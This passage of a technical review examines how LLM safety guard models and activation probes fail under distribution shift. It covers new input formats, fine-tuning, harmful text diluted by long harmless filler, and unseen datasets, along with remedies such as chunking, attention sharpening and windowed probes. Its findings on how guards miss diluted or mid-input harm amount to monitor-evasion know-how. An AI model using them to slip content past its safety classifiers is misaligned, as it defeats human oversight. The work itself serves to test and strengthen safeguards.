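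This broader training only slightly lowered UniGuard's F1 on familiar tasks. Across eight tests of ordinary prompts and responses, the drop was 0.35 points on average and 1.0 at worst. Six of the tests come from the same datasets as the training cases, which may have helped, but the changes on the other two were also small (−0.7 and +0.1).

UniGuard's results are encouraging for retrieval because a small guard learned a new format from a few thousand examples without forgetting the old ones. But UniGuard was trained to detect harm in agents' actions, while a guard for retrieval must detect a harmful question among documents that are irrelevant to the verdict. A guard could learn to do the first without learning to do the second.

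Other developers have broadened their training data on a larger scale. *AprielGuard* (2025) presents an 8-billion-parameter guard model from the software company ServiceNow, trained on about 328,000 synthetic examples. The examples cover single prompts, conversations and agents' workflows, and are up to 32,000 tokens long. The developers also added typos, swapped characters, rewording and changes in word order to make the guard less sensitive to superficial changes in the text.

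In this training set, format is correlated with the label. By the published counts, 29% of the conversations are unsafe, compared with 51% of the standalone prompts, so training could bias the guard towards labelling conversations "safe". ServiceNow's developers found that AprielGuard outperformed Llama Guard and Granite Guardian, particularly on multi-step cases. These guards also differ in their underlying models and harm categories, so we can't tell from this comparison how much the new formats contributed.

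### Turning conversations into lists

A developer can also convert unfamiliar inputs into a simpler format and train the guard on that. In *Defensive M2S* (short for "multi-turn to single-turn"), Kim (2026) reduced each conversation to a list of the user's messages, leaving out the assistant's replies. Kim fine-tuned three guard models on 779 conversations, about half of them harmful, in one of three layouts: a hyphenated list, a numbered list, or lines of Python code. For comparison, Kim also trained each guard on the full conversations.

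The table shows recall on SafeDialBench, a benchmark of 2,037 conversations in which users work towards something harmful over several turns. Each figure is an average over three training runs.

| Guard model | Full conversation | Hyphens | Numbers | Python |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 | 75.1% | 24.1% | 24.5% | 17.2% |
| Nemotron Safety Guard | 99.0% | 67.6% | 87.8% | 82.9% |
| Qwen3Guard | 54.9% | 93.8% | 33.6% | 30.6% |

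Kim emphasises Qwen3Guard's 39-point gain with hyphenated lists, which also cut the input from 3,231 tokens to 173. It is the only improvement among nine comparisons. The hyphenated and numbered lists contain the same messages, so the difference between 93.8% with hyphens and 33.6% with numbers can't come from the content. The hyphen version of the guard may flag nearly everything, but Kim gives no false positive rate for SafeDialBench.

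The other evidence on false alarms is limited. With the hyphenated list, Llama Guard caught 98% of the harmful conversations in a separate set of 195 and flagged only about 1% of the harmless ones. The high detection rate did not carry over to SafeDialBench, where Llama Guard caught 24% with the same layout.

Training on all three layouts together, which resembles UniGuard's approach, did worse than training on the best single layout. Qwen3Guard's recall with hyphens fell from 93.8% to 31.4%, and Nemotron's with numbers fell from 87.8% to 37.8%. UniGuard improved with mixed formats even without its special losses, so variety alone is unlikely to be the cause. Kim had far fewer source examples per layout than Pham and colleagues had training examples in total. Kim's results were also unstable, and Nemotron's recall with hyphens ranged from 43% to 90% depending only on the random seed used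 in training.

The savings in computation also need some unpacking. Kim calculates that the lists required 93 times fewer tokens to prepare and train on. For a conversation of $n$ turns, with $U$ tokens in each user message and $R$ in each reply, the full-conversation method trains on the first turn, then the first two, and so on:

$$\sum_{k=1}^{n} k(U+R) = \frac{n(n+1)}{2}(U+R)$$

With ten turns and 100 tokens per message, training on the conversation as it stands after each turn takes 11,000 tokens, and an LLM must read another 10,000 to generate the replies. The list of user messages takes about 1,000. If the replies already existed, training once on the complete conversation would take only 2,000, so most of the saving comes from skipping the partial conversations, which teach a guard to notice harm before a conversation ends. The list also hides any sign that the assistant has begun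 to comply, as Kim acknowledges.

### From synthetic conversations to human ones

Developers often train on synthetic conversations because real harmful ones are scarce. In *Stateful Guardrails for Multi-Turn LLM Systems*, Mishra, Chukkapalli and Naik (2026) tested how well such training transfers. Their classifier, CRA-Net, is a small network that tracks three signals across turns: how far the conversation has moved from its opening topic, how much sensitive information has accumulated, and whether the assistant is refusing less often. They trained it on synthetic conversations with eight user messages each.

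Mishra and colleagues' first benchmark used 75 fixed templates, and CRA-Net reached an AUROC of 0.993 on it, where 1 is perfect ranking and 0.5 is chance. They then used an LLM to write eight rewordings of each template and retrained the classifier on the more varied conversations. Its AUROC fell to 0.829, because the high score had depended partly on recognising particular sentences. Another version, whose training discouraged it from relying on features specific to one kind of harm, scored 0.919 on both benchmarks.

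The transfer test used 750 harmful conversations, described in the paper as human-written, and 222 ordinary chats, all with three user messages. CRA-Net achieved an AUROC of 0.919 without further training. However, at the threshold that had caught 90% of harmful synthetic conversations, it caught only 21% of the human-written ones, with 2% false positives. The ranking carried over much better than the threshold, so a developer who trains on synthetic data would need some real examples to set a new threshold.

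Even the ranking may overstate how well the classifier detects harm, because the harmful and harmless conversations came from different collections and a classifier could separate them partly by style or subject. Qwen3Guard's smallest model scored 0.997 on the same test with no training on these synthetic conversations, while Llama Guard 3's smallest scored 0.695.

New kinds of harm were a harder test than new authors. Mishra and colleagues left one of several kinds out of training and tested CRA-Net on it. When the model was trained on two kinds, its average AUROC on the omitted kind was 0.384, worse than chance. Training on four raised the average to 0.628, although the score remained below 0.5 for two of the five kinds. Part of the problem was that the data allowed a classifier to use names as a shortcut. In one category, the harmless conversations were about famous historical figures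 and contained more recognisable names than the harmful ones about private people, so a classifier that associated names with risk ranked the harmless conversations as riskier.

### When familiar tests favour the wrong model

A developer who tries several training methods usually chooses between the resulting models by their scores on data held back from training. *Baszta* (Górski, Jakalak and Jakubowski, 2026) gives an example of how this can go wrong. Baszta is a Polish classifier with 124 million parameters and five categories: hate, vulgarity, sexual content, crime and self-harm. Its test for distribution shift, Gadzi Język, consists of 520 prompts, mostly direct instructions to an AI model, whereas most of Baszta's training texts are statements.

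The table compares three versions by macro F1, the average of the F1 scores for the five categories.

| Version | Familiar data | Shifted data |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0.9111 | 0.699 |
| Extra weight on rare categories | 0.9136 | 0.656 |
| Average of all token vectors | 0.9138 | 0.606 |

The order is exactly reversed, so a developer choosing by the familiar test would have picked the worst model on shifted data. Górski and colleagues offer only weak evidence for their conclusion that accuracy on familiar data and robustness are in tension. The familiar scores differ by less than 0.003, and the 95% confidence interval for the standard version on shifted data runs from 0.49 to 0.80, partly because only four of the 520 prompts are vulgar. The team had also chosen the standard version for its performance on this test, which gave it an advantage over the later variants. On four other Polish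 benchmarks, they found no consistent difference between the three. The safer conclusion is that a tiny lead on familiar data is almost useless for predicting performance after a shift.

Górski and colleagues augmented the training text with typos, missing accents and look-alike characters, which helped somewhat on the shifted test. Macro F1 rose from 0.601 to 0.611 for HerBERT, the Polish language model they eventually used, and from 0.158 to 0.211 for a multilingual model, but fell from 0.282 to 0.269 for a third.

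Adding examples in the right format had a larger effect. The researchers generated short harmful instructions in Polish to match the style of the shifted prompts, and these made up about 5% of the training set. Removing all the synthetic data lowered macro F1 from 0.633 to 0.472, the largest drop in any of their ablations. This is good evidence that a few well-chosen examples can help with a shift the developer knows about in advance. It is weaker evidence about unexpected shifts, because the researchers modelled the new examples on the test prompts.

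Some of the reported gains also depend on a test set with no safe text. F1 for crime rose from 0.675 to 0.985 after Górski and colleagues added synthetic crime prompts. But 505 of the 520 test prompts are labelled as crime, so a classifier that flagged all 520 would also score 0.985. The thresholds behind the 0.699 in the table also make Baszta flag every safe text as crime. With thresholds chosen on data that includes safe text, its false positive rate was 5.5% and its macro F1 on the shifted test was 0.496, compared with 0.462 for a simple classifier based on counts of words and letter sequences.

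### Can fine-tuning damage a guard model?

Fine-tuning can also overwrite what a guard model already knows. Hossain, Puppala and colleagues (2026), in *When Safety Geometry Collapses*, fine-tuned three guards on 2,000 harmless examples from Alpaca, a dataset of instructions and answers. They then measured how well the models' internal activations still separated harmful from harmless prompts. Their separation score divides the distance between the average activations of the two groups by the spread within them:

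$$FS = \frac{\lVert \mu_{harmful} - \mu_{harmless} \rVert}{\sigma_{harmful} + \sigma_{harmless}}$$

They also gave each model 20 harmful prompts and counted the outputs that contained words typical of a refusal.

| Guard model | Refusals | Distance between groups | Separation score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Granite Guardian 2B | 85% → 0% | 12.19 → 0.00 | 0.68 → 0.00 |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 5% → 15% | 12.34 → 9.97 | 0.62 → 0.47 |
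| WildGuard | 35% → 5% | 11.03 → 7.94 | 0.97 → 1.01 |

Granite Guardian stopped distinguishing the two groups. Hossain and colleagues suggest that guard models represent harm in a few internal directions, which makes them efficient but fragile. Its exact zeros could also come from a numerical fault during training, and one model is not enough to tell which explanation is right. The other two guards kept most of their separation, and WildGuard's score rose slightly, because the spread within each group shrank along with the distance between the groups.

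The refusal counts are a poor measure of a guard's accuracy because a guard's job is to output a label. Llama Guard "refused" only one of the 20 prompts before any fine-tuning, and the increase to three counts as an improvement even though its separation score fell. Counting how many harmful prompts each guard labelled unsafe would have shown the practical damage more clearly.

Hossain and colleagues reduced the damage by adding a penalty for changes along the internal directions that best separate harmful from harmless text. The penalty uses 40 harmful and 40 harmless labelled prompts, some of them repeated. Granite Guardian's refusal rate recovered to 75% and its separation score to 0.55. WildGuard's refusal rate recovered only to 20%, compared with 35% originally.

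Unlike labelled safety data, the Alpaca data used in this experiment teaches a model to follow instructions without rewarding it for telling harmful text from harmless text. UniGuard lost almost nothing on familiar tasks, even though training updated all its parameters, because each batch required it to make that distinction. Labels do not remove the risk entirely, as Llama Guard's poor results on Kim's lists show.

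Adapting a guard to a medical or legal service may fall between these cases. If all the new examples are harmless and labelled "safe", the guard can reduce its loss by answering "safe" more often. That would no longer be enough if the training data also included harmful examples from the same field. Testing the guard on its original tasks after training would show whether its performance on them had dropped.

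## Why is harmful text missed in long inputs, and what restores detection?

Guard models that catch most harmful text in short inputs miss most of it in very long ones. Chen and colleagues tested 15 configurations of 13 guard models on inputs of about 250 to 32,000 words. As the inputs grew longer, recall on unsafe examples fell by an average of 50 percentage points, while recall on safe examples changed by about one point.

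For each input, the researchers took a labelled example from one of 17 public safety benchmarks and surrounded it with passages from English Wikipedia. They first discarded any passage flagged by any of several guard models, so the correct label for the whole input was the example's label. The table shows recall on unsafe inputs for six of the configurations.

| Guard model | 250 words | 1,000 words | 4,000 words | 32,000 words |
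|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-safeguard 20B | 84% | 82% | 81% | 69% |
| PolyGuard | 92% | 89% | 87% | 50% |
| Qwen3Guard 8B (strict) | 88% | 85% | 80% | 33% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 66% | 38% | 26% | 15% |
| Llama Guard 4 | 56% | 25% | 9% | 7% |
| WildGuard | 86% | 76% | 14% | 0% |

The loss of recall varied widely around the average. The two Llama Guard models had lost about half their recall once inputs reached 1,000 words, while PolyGuard had lost only five points at 4,000 words.

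Recall on safe examples also held steady only on average. As the input grew, eleven configurations labelled more of these examples "safe", by about eight points on average. The other four did worse, largely because they stopped producing a readable verdict, which Chen and colleagues counted as an error. At 32,000 words, about 40% of WildGuard's outputs had no readable verdict, so its recall of zero is partly due to formatting failures. Most of the other models labelled more inputs "safe" instead.

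General LLMs have a similar problem. Ghorbanpour and Fraser (2025), in *Evaluating the Sensitivity of LLMs to Harmful Contents in Long Input*, gave three models of 7 or 8 billion parameters a numbered list of sentences and asked which were toxic, offensive or hateful. Adding harmless sentences while keeping the number of harmful ones fixed lowered both recall and precision. Precision would fall anyway, since more harmless sentences mean more chances of a false alarm, but the drop in recall means the models missed a larger share of the harmful sentences. The models often listed about the right number of sentences even when they picked the wrong ones.

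### Dilution or length?

Adding harmless text to an input makes it longer and reduces the share of it that is harmful. Chen and colleagues separated these effects with a second set of inputs, which they made equally long by repeating the harmful example instead of adding harmless text.

| Filler | Recall at 250 words | Recall at 32,000 words |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless passages | 76% | 25% |
| The harmful example, repeated | 85% | 68% |

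Recall fell by 51 points with harmless filler and by 18 with repetition, so dilution seems to account for about two thirds of the loss. The rest may come from limits on how much text a model can accept, or from text at positions that were rare in its training.

The two-thirds estimate may be too high, because repeating the example removes the dilution but also gives the model dozens or hundreds of chances to detect the harm. Length might reduce detection of a single harmful passage more than this test suggests.

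Recall also fell as the harmful share of the input shrank. For prompts, it was 74% when the harmful example made up at least half of the input and 32% when it made up less than 0.5%. The type of filler mattered less. With real chat conversations, program code or Chinese Wikipedia in place of English Wikipedia, average recall for six guard models still fell by 33 to 41 points.

Length can harm other kinds of classifier more. In *Auditing and Adapting kNNGuard for Long-Context Prompts*, Ronchetti (2026) studied a method that needs no training. It compares an LLM's activations at the last token of an input with its activations on 100 labelled examples, then labels the input by a vote among the nearest examples. On a harmful-content benchmark, the method's AUROC fell from 0.742 for inputs of up to 256 tokens to 0.554, little better than chance, for inputs of more than 1,000.

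A likelier cause than dilution is that activations change systematically with length, so a long input no longer resembles the short labelled examples, whatever its content. Ronchetti names dilution as one of the causes, but the harm in these inputs was not confined to one small part, since a separate text-matching model could rank the long prompts about equally well from their first, middle or last 256 tokens. Using longer labelled examples for longer inputs, with no other change, raised the AUROC to 0.722.

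### From attention to the verdict

To find out how dilution changes a verdict, Chen and colleagues examined the attention of six guard models. Attention is the step in which a language model combines information from the tokens it has read. Each of its many attention heads gives every token a raw score $s_j$ and converts the scores into shares that add up to 1:

$$a_j = \frac{e^{s_j}}{\sum_k e^{s_k}}$$

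Suppose 50 harmful tokens each have an attention score of 3 and all other tokens have a score of 0. The harmful tokens receive 83% of the attention when there are 200 harmless tokens, but 9% when there are 10,000. Their share falls even though their scores stay the same, because the softmax denominator sums over all tokens and so grows with the length of the input.

The effect was milder in the real models. At the token where a model produces its verdict, the share of attention on the harmful example fell by a factor of 3 to 5 as the input grew 128-fold. The share did not fall when the filler was the harmful example itself.

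Adding harmless text also shrank the margin of the "unsafe" logit over the "safe" logit in all six models. In several, the margin often became negative, which reverses the verdict. Across 48 combinations of model and length, less attention to the harmful example was associated with a smaller margin (a correlation of 0.65 after adjusting for length), and a smaller margin was associated with lower recall (0.83). Chen and colleagues describe this as consistent with a causal chain but not proof of one.

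On inputs of 8,000 to 32,000 words, they then blocked the model's attention to everything except the harmful example and the surrounding instructions, and recall rose from 48% to 70%. When they left an equal amount of random filler visible instead, recall fell to 24%. Shortening the input therefore helps only if the harmful part remains visible.

Oddly, however, the models still returned "unsafe" 24% of the time when they could see no harmful text, only passages that had passed a safety filter. Blocking attention may itself change the verdict, so part of the 70% could also be an artefact.

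Another intervention left the whole input visible but increased attention to the harmful example. About 5% of the attention heads attended more to the example than to the filler at every length. Multiplying their attention to the example by eight raised recall by 6.4 points, while doing the same to randomly chosen heads slightly lowered it. This is better evidence that attention plays a causal role, but the gain is much smaller than the loss of recall on long inputs, so those heads are evidently only part of the mechanism.

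### Splitting the input or sharpening attention

When harmful text is too small a share of the input to be detected, the simplest remedy is to increase that share by splitting the input. In *chunked detection*, the system divides the input into pieces of 64 to 512 words, runs the guard model on each one, and labels the whole input unsafe if any piece is unsafe.

*Attention-head sharpening* keeps the input whole and divides the raw attention scores in the selected heads by a number below 1 before converting them into shares. Dividing by 0.5 doubles the scores, so the harmful tokens in the example above score 6 instead of 3, and their share among 10,000 harmless tokens rises from 9% to 67%. This works only if the heads still score harmful tokens above the rest, so Chen and colleagues applied it to heads that did so at every length.

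The table shows average F1 for six guard models on the Wikipedia test. It uses one fixed setting for each method.

| Method | 250 words | 4,000 words | 32,000 words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 82.7 | 59.8 | 40.2 |
| Pieces of 256 words | 81.7 | 79.4 | 78.1 |
| Sharpening in 10% of heads | 83.7 | 74.2 | 56.2 |

Splitting nearly eliminated the effect of length. Sharpening recovered much of the loss at 4,000 words but less than half of it at 32,000.

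The full method also includes *routing*, which picks the setting from a table based on the input's length and whether it is a prompt or a response. The system runs the unchanged model first and accepts any "unsafe" verdict, so the extra step can only add detections. Over five benchmarks, routed splitting raised the average score by 22 points and routed sharpening by 13. Two of the benchmarks contain only deliberate attacks, and on the three that also contain safe text, the gains were 22 and 15 points.

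A single fixed piece size gave 20.4 of the 21.8 points, so an operator could skip the routing table and keep nearly all the benefit.

Splitting long inputs helped most with the models whose detection had dropped the most. It added 40 points for each of two Nemotron guards but only 1.8 for Qwen3Guard in strict mode, and it slightly lowered PolyGuard's average. Part of YuFeng-XGuard's 23-point gain came from a benchmark on which 88% of its outputs had been unreadable before splitting.

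Splitting takes more computation than sharpening. At 32,000 words, the routed version of splitting processed 2.9 times as many tokens as a single call, compared with 1.8 times for sharpening. But splitting works with any classifier, including a closed service, while sharpening requires access to the model's attention.

False alarms are the more serious drawback, because the classifier can wrongly flag any piece. With 512-word pieces, the false positive rate on the Wikipedia test rose from 14% for a single piece to 35% for 64 pieces. With 64-word pieces, the rate reached 75% for a 32,000-word input, which has 512 pieces. Routing avoids the worst settings, but it still raised the overall rate from 17% to 29%. Some of the safe examples come from benchmarks whose examples are designed to sound dangerous, so the rate on ordinary requests should be lower.

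The filler has the opposite bias. If errors on the pieces were independent, the rise from 14% to 35% would imply a false alarm on only about 0.4% of the added pieces. But Chen and colleagues had already removed every passage flagged by their filtering models, which came from the same list as the models they tested. Unfiltered documents would probably trigger more false alarms, so an operator should measure the false positive rate on real long inputs before choosing a piece size.

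Splitting also requires at least one piece to be recognisably harmful by itself. A boundary can cut a harmful passage in two, but overlapping the pieces helps to prevent this. *AprielGuard* tested a small classifier limited to 512 tokens by splitting inputs into overlapping pieces and taking the highest score from any piece. Overlap doesn't help when the harm depends on a connection between distant parts of a text.

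In another task from Ronchetti's study, the classifier had to decide whether an answer agreed with a retrieved passage, which requires comparing the two. Splitting the text into 256-token pieces and matching each one against labelled examples gave results close to chance.

### Averages, maximums and windows

The effect of dilution is easy to calculate for probes because they combine token scores using an explicit rule. Kramár and colleagues compared several such rules in Gemini 2.5 Flash probes trained to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. The 3,175 training examples were short, but the tests included long inputs built by adding code repositories to a request. The harmless long inputs averaged more than 900,000 tokens.

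The simplest probe gives every token a score and averages them. Suppose 50 harmful tokens have a score of +4, all the others have −0.5, and a positive average means "unsafe". For an input of $n$ tokens, the average is

$$\frac{50 \times 4 - 0.5\,(n - 50)}{n}$$

For a 100-token input, the average score is 1.75, a clear detection. For a 10,000-token input, it is −0.48, almost the same as for an input with no harmful tokens. The verdict becomes "safe" once the input is longer than 450 tokens. In the Gemini study, the averaging probe missed 99.1% of attacks in long inputs.

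An attention probe replaces the plain average with a weighted one and learns which tokens should count more. If $y_j$ is the processed activation at token $j$, and $q$ and $v$ are learned vectors, one head of the probe computes

$$\frac{\sum_j e^{q \cdot y_j}\,(v \cdot y_j)}{\sum_j e^{q \cdot y_j}}$$

The weights have the same form as attention inside an LLM, so enough harmless tokens can outweigh the harmful ones here too. This probe missed 87.9% of the long attacks and raised no false alarms on long harmless inputs, which means it was labelling almost everything "safe" rather than making erratic predictions.

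Taking the highest token score removes dilution, because the 50 harmful tokens still produce a maximum of +4 however much harmless text surrounds them. MultiMax, the version by Kramár and colleagues, takes the maximum for each of several learned scoring directions and adds the results.

The drawback is that one wrongly scored token can now decide the verdict. Suppose the probe has a one-in-a-million chance of scoring a harmless token above the threshold, and that these errors are independent. The chance of at least one false alarm in $n$ tokens is

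$$1 - (1 - 10^{-6})^n$$

If each harmless token had an independent one-in-a-million chance of triggering a false alarm, the chance of at least one false alarm would be 0.1% for an input of 1,000 tokens and about 59% for one of 900,000. Real errors tend to cluster because neighbouring tokens have similar activations, which would reduce the number of inputs affected. Even so, one MultiMax probe raised false alarms on 7.8% of the long harmless inputs, and a version with 20 heads did so on 82%. Both missed fewer than 1% of the long attacks. The researchers had set the thresholds on short inputs, where such rare errors affect few inputs. Thresholds chosen on long inputs would have been higher and caused fewer false alarms.

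A rolling window is a compromise between the two rules. The probe averages the scores in every run of, say, ten consecutive tokens and then takes the highest average. *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (2025) describes this rule for a simple linear probe:

$$\max_i \; \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} s_{i+t}$$

where $s_{i+t}$ is a token's score and $T$ is the length of the window. With ten-token windows and the scores from the earlier example, a harmful run of ten tokens gives an average of +4 in an input of any length. A single stray token at +4 among neighbours at −0.5 gives −0.05, just below zero. It would take a larger error, or several errors close together, to cause a false alarm. Kramár and colleagues combined this rule with the attention probe by using learned weights inside each window.

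False alarms still become more likely as the number of windows grows, and harmless text can contain a run of suspicious words. He, Sel and colleagues (2026) found in *Segment-Level Coherence for Robust Harmful Intent Probing in LLMs* that probes often flagged legitimate scientific discussions because of a few technical terms. Their probe averages the scores of the eight highest-scoring 16-token windows instead of relying mainly on the highest. During training, they also penalised uneven scores within harmless conversations, but not within harmful ones, where the evidence may appear in separate places.

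At a false positive rate of 1%, this method improved detection by about 36% over strong earlier probes. It reduces the influence of an isolated term but doesn't rule it out, because the eight windows it requires can overlap. One token with an extreme score affects 16 consecutive windows, enough to fill all eight places. The gains were much smaller on general conversations, which averaged 300 tokens, than on the chemistry conversations, which averaged about 3,000. He et al. attribute this partly to the length and partly to looser definitions of harm in the general data.

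Windows also helped the method Ronchetti studied. Taking activations at every 256th token and averaging the two highest scores raised the method's AUROC on long harmful-content inputs from 0.722 to 0.828.

### Long training data or a new architecture?

Kramár and colleagues also trained an attention probe directly on long inputs, which lets us compare changing the training data with changing the architecture. In the table, "test error" is a weighted average over all their tests, in which false alarms on ordinary traffic count ten times as much as misses.

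| Classifier | Long attacks missed | False alarms, long inputs | Multi-turn attacks missed | Test error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of token scores | 99.1% | 0.5% | 63.3% | 6.2% |
| Attention probe | 87.9% | 0.0% | 35.9% | 3.5% |
| Attention probe, long training | 1.3% | 1.2% | 29.3% | 2.4% |
| MultiMax | 0.4% | 7.8% | 30.5% | 5.4% |
| Rolling-window attention | 3.0% | 1.2% | 26.3% | 2.6% |
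| Gemini 2.5 Flash, prompted | 6.1% | 0.7% | 13.5% | 2.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, prompted | 55.4% | 0.2% | 27.4% | 3.7% |

Training on long inputs cut the attention probe's miss rate from 87.9% to 1.3%, which shows that the architecture can learn weights that withstand dilution. The probe had originally failed because its short training examples did not require such weights. The rolling-window probe, trained only on short inputs, missed 3.0% with about the same false positive rate.

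The difference in cost was much larger. Training on long inputs cost 22 times as much, mainly because the activations for up to a million tokens per example don't fit in the processors' memory. A developer training one probe might accept that, but Kramár and colleagues were comparing many designs, each with 100 random starting points, and would have faced the higher cost on every run.

They also used AlphaEvolve, a system in which an LLM repeatedly rewrites a program to improve its score, to search about 2,500 probe designs. It found a design close to MultiMax by itself, and its final design missed 4.8% of long attacks. The search used some long inputs to score candidates but never trained a probe on them. This may be a practical compromise, because testing a design on long inputs takes much less compute than training on them.

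The new architecture helps with the shift to longer inputs but isn't a better classifier in general. On a set of public datasets without that shift, the ordinary attention probe did as well as any of the new designs. On Gemini's short attack prompts, the rolling-window probe missed 8.6%, compared with 10.0% for the ordinary probe.

Neither approach helped much with attacks spread over several turns of a conversation. The probe with long training missed 29.3% of these and the rolling-window probe missed 26.3%, compared with 35.9% for the ordinary attention probe. In this dataset, the conversations start harmlessly and gradually become malicious, so the classifier must connect several messages that may each look acceptable, rather than find one harmful passage in a long input. The training data also contained only 41 such attacks.

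One probe in the study missed 5.4% of the multi-turn attacks, but it also flagged 75% of the harmless conversations about security. Gemini 2.5 Flash, used as a prompted classifier, missed 13.5% of the attacks and flagged 20% of the harmless conversations. It caught more of these attacks than most of the probes did, but cost far more per input. Flash Lite missed more than half of the long attacks, so a general LLM is not necessarily robust to length either.

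### Why does one document do most of the damage?

These results seem to conflict with the retrieval experiment, in which a single passage caused most of the flips and further passages added few. If dilution explains missed harm, one might expect each new passage to make detection steadily worse. She and colleagues concluded that length was probably not the main cause.

The harmful share doesn't fall steadily, however. Suppose a query has 100 characters and each passage has 1,000, the minimum in that experiment.

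| Passages | Query's share of the text |
|---|---|
| 0 | 100% |
| 1 | 9% |
| 5 | 2% |
| 10 | 1% |

Adding the first passage lowers the query's share by 91 percentage points, and the next four together lower it by only seven more. If verdicts depend on the share, most of the change in verdicts should come with the first passage.

The two studies also cover different lengths. Five passages of the minimum size contain roughly 800 words, near the bottom of Chen and colleagues' range. In Chen and colleagues' test, recall fell by about 12 points on average between 250 and 1,000 words, not far from the seven-point rise in misses that She and colleagues measured. The largest losses came in inputs longer than ten passages would be.

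The query's position may also have helped. In the retrieval experiment, the query always came last, after a heading that identified it. Chen and colleagues found that guard models detected harmful text better at the beginning or end of a prompt than in the middle. The gap was 31 points in prompts of 16,000 words.

Dilution still cannot explain all the flips. It should push verdicts on harmful queries towards "safe", yet Llama Guard 3 and Llama Guard 4 flipped almost as often towards "unsafe" until more passages were added. Perhaps the first passage, or the template that comes with it, disturbs verdicts in both directions, and dilution becomes the stronger influence as more text is added.

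It is unclear how the relevance of the added text affects detection. Chen and colleagues found that recall was 2 to 4 points higher when the filler was on the same subject as the harmful example, perhaps because it kept the input on the risky topic. A study by She and colleagues found that relevant passages usually caused slightly more flips on responses than random ones. Recall and flip rates measure different things, so both results could be right, but neither study explains the difference.

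It is also unclear whether harmless text takes attention away from the harmful part or counts as evidence that the input is safe. She and colleagues suggest that classifiers may associate encyclopedic prose with safe content. Repeating the harmful example cannot distinguish between these explanations, because it removes both possible causes at once. Meaningless filler, such as shuffled words, would take up the same space without resembling a safe document. If recall fell as far with that filler as with harmless text, competition for attention would be the better explanation.

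## Do the gains carry over to data the classifier has never seen?

Developers usually test a remedy on the shift they built it for. UniGuard was trained on agent logs and did well on other agent logs, and Baszta's developers modelled some training examples on their test prompts. Operators also need to know how a classifier handles text from a source its developers didn't plan for. Classifiers score much lower on such text, and the standard methods have barely narrowed the gap.

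### Leaving out a whole dataset

To test a classifier, developers normally set aside a random part of their data, perhaps a fifth, and train on the rest. Five-fold cross-validation repeats this five times, setting aside a different fifth each time. If the data come from 18 datasets, the training and test parts both contain text from all 18. The score therefore measures how well the classifier handles new text from the same sources.

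*Leave-one-dataset-out* testing splits the data by source instead. The developer trains on every dataset except one, tests on that one, and repeats the process until each dataset has had its turn. If $D_i$ is the dataset left out, the score is

$$\text{score}_i = M\left(f_{\mathcal{D} \setminus D_i},\; D_i\right)$$

where $f_{\mathcal{D} \setminus D_i}$ is the classifier trained on all the others and $M$ is the measure of performance. Each dataset requires a separate training run, which takes minutes for a probe but could be very expensive for a large guard model. A cheaper variant is to train on one dataset and test on the others, as *Efficient Safety Guardrails through Latent Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning with On-Demand Trace Reconstruction* did with three datasets.

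Fomin compared the two kinds of test on about 105,000 inputs from 18 public datasets. Malicious inputs, such as harmful requests and instructions planted in emails, made up 47%, and the rest were harmless inputs such as general questions and business emails. The classifiers were linear probes, which compute a weighted sum of an LLM's activations at the end of the user's message. Fomin treated two closely related datasets as one, which left 17 to test in turn.

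The measure was AUC, another name for AUROC. It is the probability that a randomly chosen malicious input $x^+$ gets a higher score $s$ than a randomly chosen harmless one $x^-$:

$$AUC = P\left(s(x^+) > s(x^-)\right)$$

| LLM | AUC, cross-validation | AUC, leave-one-dataset-out |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.996 | 0.912 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 0.999 | 0.920 |
| Qwen-3.5-4B | 0.998 | 0.845 |
| Qwen-3.5-2B | 0.998 | 0.829 |

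Fomin gives the gaps as 8.0 to 16.5 percentage points. For Llama-3.1-8B, the probe put 0.4% of pairs in the wrong order under cross-validation and 8.8% on new datasets. The official test splits that some datasets provide didn't reveal the problem either, with an AUC of 0.997. Using a much larger LLM didn't solve it, since a probe on Llama-3.3-70B scored 0.910 on left-out datasets.

These averages are a poor guide to accuracy on any particular new source. On one public collection, accuracy was 94.5% on the official test split and 69.1% when the whole collection was left out of training. On another, it fell only from 97.9% to 96.7%. The Llama-3.1-8B probe caught 91% of the harmful requests in AdvBench but 43% of those in HarmBench, a similar benchmark. It caught 99% of a set of instructions planted in the output of agents' tools, while the Qwen-3.5-2B probe caught none.

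Part of the loss comes from the threshold. The best threshold ranged from 0.01 to 0.73 across the left-out datasets, so no single setting suited all of them, and an operator could not have known the right one in advance. The classifier's ranking of examples also suffered, with an AUC of only 0.655 within one dataset of planted instructions.

Truly new data could be harder to classify than the data in this test. AdvBench and HarmBench resemble each other, so when only one is left out, the probe can still learn from the other. When Fomin left out both, accuracy on them fell from 71% to 45%. The test also controls only the probe's training data. The underlying LLM may have been trained on a public benchmark, a concern that *Domain Generalization in-the-Wild* (2025) raises about tests of pretrained image models.

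### Recognising the source instead of the harm

A *shortcut* is a cue that predicts the label in the training data but has little to do with harm. Classifiers can easily learn shortcuts from public datasets because many of these datasets contain only one label. Of the 17 datasets in Fomin's test, six are entirely malicious and five are entirely harmless. A classifier that recognises the style of a collection of harmless emails can label every email in it correctly without judging the content.

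Based on the published counts, a classifier that always gave the more common label in each text's source dataset would be correct about 90% of the time. It would have learned nothing about harm and would have no basis for classifying texts from a new dataset.

Fomin trained a classifier to identify which dataset a text came from using the LLM's activations, and it was right 89.1% of the time, compared with about 6% for guessing. Its accuracy rose to 96.6% with features from a *sparse autoencoder*, a network that rewrites the activations as a long list of features, only a few of which are active at once. Ideally, each feature matches a recognisable concept. These results show that the activations contain information about the source, but not that the safety probe uses it.

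To look for shortcuts in the probe itself, Fomin measured how much each feature's weight depends on a single dataset. If $w_j$ is the weight of feature $j$ in a probe trained on everything, and $w_j^{(-i)}$ is its weight when dataset $i$ is left out, the feature's *retention* is

$$r_j = \min_i \frac{w_j^{(-i)}}{w_j}$$

Suppose a feature has a weight of 2.0 in the full probe, and weights of 1.9, 1.8 and 0.1 when the developer leaves out each of three datasets in turn. Its retention is 0.1/2.0, or 0.05, so nearly all of its weight depends on the third dataset. Fomin counts a feature as a shortcut if its retention is below 0.5. Of the 50 features with the largest weights, 14 (28%) were shortcuts for Llama-3.1-8B and 22 (44%) for Gemma-3-27B. These shares depend heavily on the cut-off, and Llama's ranges from 14% with a cut-off of 0.3 to 56% with 0.7.

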